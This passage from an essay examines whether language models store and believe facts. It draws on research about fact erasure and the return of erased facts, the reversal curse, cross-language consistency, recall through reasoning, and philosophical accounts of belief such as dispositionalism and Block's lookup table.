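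The location they report has a similar problem. Erasure worked as well when restricted to three kinds of matrix as when it changed every layer fully, and it failed when those three were left out. Two of them determine which tokens attention draws on, and the third helps determine which MLP neurons become active. Damaging any of them could stop the model from retrieving a fact stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues showed for ROME that the best place to intervene need not be where the fact is stored.

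The method still gives good evidence that some combination of changes can remove a body of material while leaving most other abilities in place. That supports functional discreteness for sets of facts, even when the weights involved serve many purposes. The evidence is weaker for single facts, since the erased set was a tenth of the benchmark.

### Erased facts that return

If erasure only blocks access to a fact, undoing the block should restore the fact even if the model isn't taught it again. Researchers can test this by erasing a set of facts, retraining the model on some of them, and asking it about the rest. The facts must be independent, like the birthdays of invented people, so that the rest can't be inferred from the retrained ones.

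In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several erasure methods in this way and found that most of the lost accuracy on the untaught facts came back. They also warned that an erasure method can look more reliable than it is when the model learned the facts in a short extra round of training. The Llama tests in *AI Engram* used such facts and didn't include any retraining, so we can't conclude from its low memorisation score that the facts are gone.

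Erased facts may return because the erasure taught the model to refuse or to answer badly, and retraining restored its willingness to answer. But the model still needs the information, such as a person's birthday, to answer correctly. If a model that never learned the facts doesn't improve after the same retraining, the information must have survived in the erased model's weights.

In that case the model had lost the disposition to answer but kept a trace of the facts, like the amnesic mice in which light could still evoke a memory. As with the mice, philosophers could disagree about whether the model still knew the facts in the meantime, but its failure to answer wouldn't show that nothing was stored.

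A trace that survives erasure need not be discrete. When retraining on some facts restores many others at once, the erasure most likely damaged something they shared, such as a means of access. The facts themselves could be stored separately or in the same weights. If the facts don't return, they may be gone, or the retraining may have failed to restore access.

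## Behaviour: how widely a fact governs what a model does

A model that no longer states a fact may still have a trace of it. For a dispositionalist, though, belief depends on what the model is disposed to do. Someone who believes that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club will say so when asked, draw conclusions from it, act on it when it matters, and correct people who get it wrong. To find out whether a model believes this, a dispositionalist would test it in many situations where the fact is relevant and see how often the fact governs what it does.

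### One fact in five situations

The Oasis example comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested how reliably models recall facts from Wikipedia. The table extends the example to five situations.

| Situation | Example | How a model could succeed in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Where did Oasis first play live?" | It learned an answer to this wording separately. |
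| Reversed order | "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" | It learned the reverse as a separate item. |
| Another language | The same question in Bengali | It learned the fact separately from Bengali text. |
| Two-step inference | "In which city did Oasis play their first gig?" | It guesses Manchester because the band comes from there. |
| Practical task | Check a draft article that names a different club | It has seen a corrected version of the article. |

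No single success or failure is decisive. Some failures are also excused, in Schwitzgebel's sense. A model that can't read Bengali, for example, will fail the Bengali question whatever it knows about Oasis. Slocum and colleagues used practical tasks to test implanted facts, but most evidence about facts learned in ordinary training comes from the first three situations.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the description first or all with the name first. For facts with the description first, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts with the name first,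 it never named the person from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they asked it to name the child of each parent it had identified, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. Training may have led GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals, but models without that sort of training had the same difficulty.

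Models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference but didn't apply it to what they had learned in training. A dispositionalist can say that such a model partly believes the fact, while a representationalist can say that it has stored the fact but can retrieve it in only one direction. A matrix of pairings, like the one described earlier, maps each input to its answer. Swapping its rows and columns would let it map the answer back to the input, but a transformer doesn't run its weights backwards.

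In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on reversed questions by training them on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Calderon and colleagues found that, for facts GPT-5 could complete in their original Wikipedia context, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. Letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

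Calderon and colleagues also found that, in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. They conclude that models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. That doesn't follow, because the options supply the missing name. If "Oasis" is one of four bands listed, a model that can recall the Boardwalk only when given Oasis can still check each band and pick the right one.

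A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions may have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. On invented celebrities, one method raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 86.4%, and the other raised it to 45.0%. But if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to zero. Filling the gap in "____ is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" requires going from the film to the director, so the successful training had included the reverse question in another form.

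Coda-Forno and colleagues then found that the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They suggest that the model stores two entries. This evidence is weaker than the training result. They recorded the activations where the model was about to answer, and since the two questions have different answers, we would expect some distance even if both used one trace. They reply that if the fact were unified, the pair's activations should at least be closer together than those of unrelated facts. That is reasonable, but activations still don't show how the weights are arranged.

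### The same question in 31 languages

Bandarkar and colleagues needed questions that models answer correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and easily found them. The table shows GLM-4.5-Air's results on 250 obscure questions, asked either in 31 languages or in 11 English wordings.

| Result | 31 languages | 11 English wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 0 | 70 |
| Wrong every time | 92 | 104 |
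| Mixed | 158 | 76 |

The more often a model is asked a question, the more chances it has to make a mistake. If it had an independent 2% chance of error each time, it would have a 20% chance of making at least one mistake in 11 attempts and a 47% chance in 31. But on the mixed questions, it answered correctly in only a third to a half of the languages on average, which means it failed too often for occasional mistakes to explain.

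The English wording also mattered, since 76 questions had mixed results. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, but they compared overall performance on two styles of question. That could be equal even if each style made the model miss different facts.

The model may partly believe these facts, or it may have a single trace of each fact that it fails to retrieve when asked in some languages. The second explanation has some support from the experiments in which switching off a few experts made some questions unanswerable in every language. For other questions, the model may have learned the answer separately in several languages. Researchers could test this by teaching a model an invented fact in English only and asking about it in Bengali.

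### Truths that models stop affirming

Dies and colleagues also tested whether models would keep affirming a truth after reading other material. They gave the 16 models from their probing experiments a true statement and asked whether it was true, false or neither. They then asked again after the model had read either 100 statements containing invented names or 100 about fictional places and things. The table shows percentages of all the true statements, pooled over the models.

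| | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as true at first | 61.3% | 41.2% | 40.4% |
| Accepted at first, then not after invented statements | 36.3% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| Accepted at first, then not after fictional statements | 26.1% | 24.6% | 18.4% |

After being given the invented statements, the models stopped affirming more than half of the truths they had initially accepted in each subject, including 59% of those about cities. Taken at face value, this is a serious failure of the dispositional test, because someone who believes that Surat is in India should still say so after reading about imaginary cities.

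But the test may measure how models handle a multiple-choice prompt as well as what they believe. The models initially accepted only 61.3% of the true city statements, whereas probes on their activations had classed about 94% as true. The test also lacked a comparison introduction of 100 ordinary true statements, so any long introduction might have changed some answers. The difference between the effects of invented and fictional material is better evidence that content matters, because both introductions had the same number of statements.

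The high probe score suggests that the models hold the facts about cities but answer erratically. However, the probes examined each statement without the introduction. One would have to probe each statement again after the introduction to find out whether the introduction changed how the model internally represents whether the statement is true, or only changed its answer.

### Facts that a direct question misses

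Many people can say which letter comes before Q only by reciting part of the alphabet. Some models likewise give a correct answer only if they first produce other text.

Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models the Wikipedia passage containing a fact, cut off just before the answer. They counted the fact as encoded if the model could usually complete the passage or answer a question placed at its end. They counted it as known only if the model usually got four further questions right, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11–12%.

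The definitions account for part of this gap, since a model can pass either of two tests to encode a fact but must pass all four to know it. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each of the four would pass them all only 72% of the time. "Encoded" also names a disposition to complete a passage. But the passage doesn't contain the answer, and Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess, so the answer most likely came from something in the weights.

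Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, turned reasoning on and off in the same models, which kept the weights constant. Reasoning helped even with questions that need only one step. To find out why, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with answering without reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the phrase once helped less, so the extra computation contributed to the gain. Because the filler contains no information about the question, this is good evidence that the weights held information the model had failed to use when asked directly.

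Filler didn't account for the whole benefit of reasoning, because recalling related facts also helped. When the model had to answer immediately, it wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then turned reasoning off and gave the model its own list without the statement that identified the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

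The model may never have stored "Birendra was the tenth king" as a separate fact. It may have inferred the answer by recalling the order of the kings and counting. Either way, it is disposed to give the right answer under one condition and not another. A dispositionalist can describe that exactly, but still has to decide how much preparation a model can need and still count as already believing the answer.

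Recall through reasoning can also go wrong. On the first set of questions, the model's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact it recalled along the way was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions explain part of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

Models don't automatically reason in the way that would best help them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that training can improve this reasoning. The number of facts a model can state therefore depends partly on how it has learned to reason when recalling them.

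### Belief, acceptance and fragments

A lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman called this acceptance, or treating something as true for a purpose. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't distinguish belief from acceptance in a model. An accepted claim also guides what the model does, can arise in any subject, and has to fit reasonably well with other claims, so it could meet much the same criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief.

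Beliefs should respond to evidence and otherwise stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start by studying how a model behaves when they vary the prompt, the earlier conversation, the available tools, and the model's training or standing instructions.

They support this with a comparison from neuroscience. Biologists knew that electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, and had mapped this response using signals that covered the whole body. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested those signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

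Friedman and Duede are right that a probe tested on isolated sentences can't distinguish belief from acceptance, but the problem is mostly the isolated sentences. An experimenter could apply the same probe while the model writes a speech defending a client and again while it advises a judge on the same case. If the model calls the client innocent in the speech and guilty in the advice, but the probe gives the same result both times, that would suggest the model accepted one of the claims without believing it. Researchers should let behaviour guide what they look for inside a model, but they can also use what they find there to help interpret the behaviour.

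Belief itself may vary with context. On fragmentation views, such as Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo's, different situations can draw on different parts of what a person believes. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but agree at once that "dreamt" does. Similarly, a model might believe the fact about the Boardwalk when a question starts from Oasis but not when it starts from the club.

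Schwitzgebel would say that such a model is in between believing and not believing. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) applies this view to people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they thought otherwise. In a later version of the paper, he recommends describing a person's dispositions in more detail instead of insisting on a yes or no. A fragmentation theorist would add that the dispositions should divide in an orderly way, so that the model succeeds in some kinds of situation and fails in others. Reversed questions fit this pattern well, but for languages one would need to check that the same ones fail each time. Even an orderly division wouldn't show that the model has separate traces, because a single trace could be accessible in only some situations.

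### Block's lookup table

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that two systems could have the same behavioural dispositions and still differ in whether they are intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. A similar table could contain a suitable response to every prompt about Oasis, including the Bengali question and the draft article. It would pass every test of belief, but its answers would have no common cause, so deleting one entry would change only one answer. On the view derived from Evans and Davies, the table therefore doesn't know where Oasis first played.

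A dispositionalist can reply that the table lacks some of the relevant dispositions. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, counts conscious experience among the facts that settle belief, and a table presumably feels no surprise when someone names the wrong club. This reply doesn't work for belief\*, which sets consciousness aside. Someone who uses that notion has to either accept that a sufficiently complete table believes\* things or add a requirement about how the system works. Accepting that the table believes\* things seems tolerable if the notion is meant to predict what a system will do, but not if it is meant to explain why.

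No real model could be such a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even the sensible ones vastly outnumber any model's weights. A model that handles many prompts it has never seen must therefore reuse some of its machinery for different prompts. So if we know how large a system is, we can infer something about its internals from its behaviour.

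A trained model's behaviour doesn't show how much the model reuses. A model could use the same machinery to understand every question about Oasis, have separate entries for getting from the band to the club and from the club to the band, and still behave identically to a model with a single trace for both directions. Watching a model learn would provide better evidence. A model that learns the fact in one direction and can immediately answer in the other doesn't need further training on the reverse, whereas the models that Berglund and colleagues trained clearly did.
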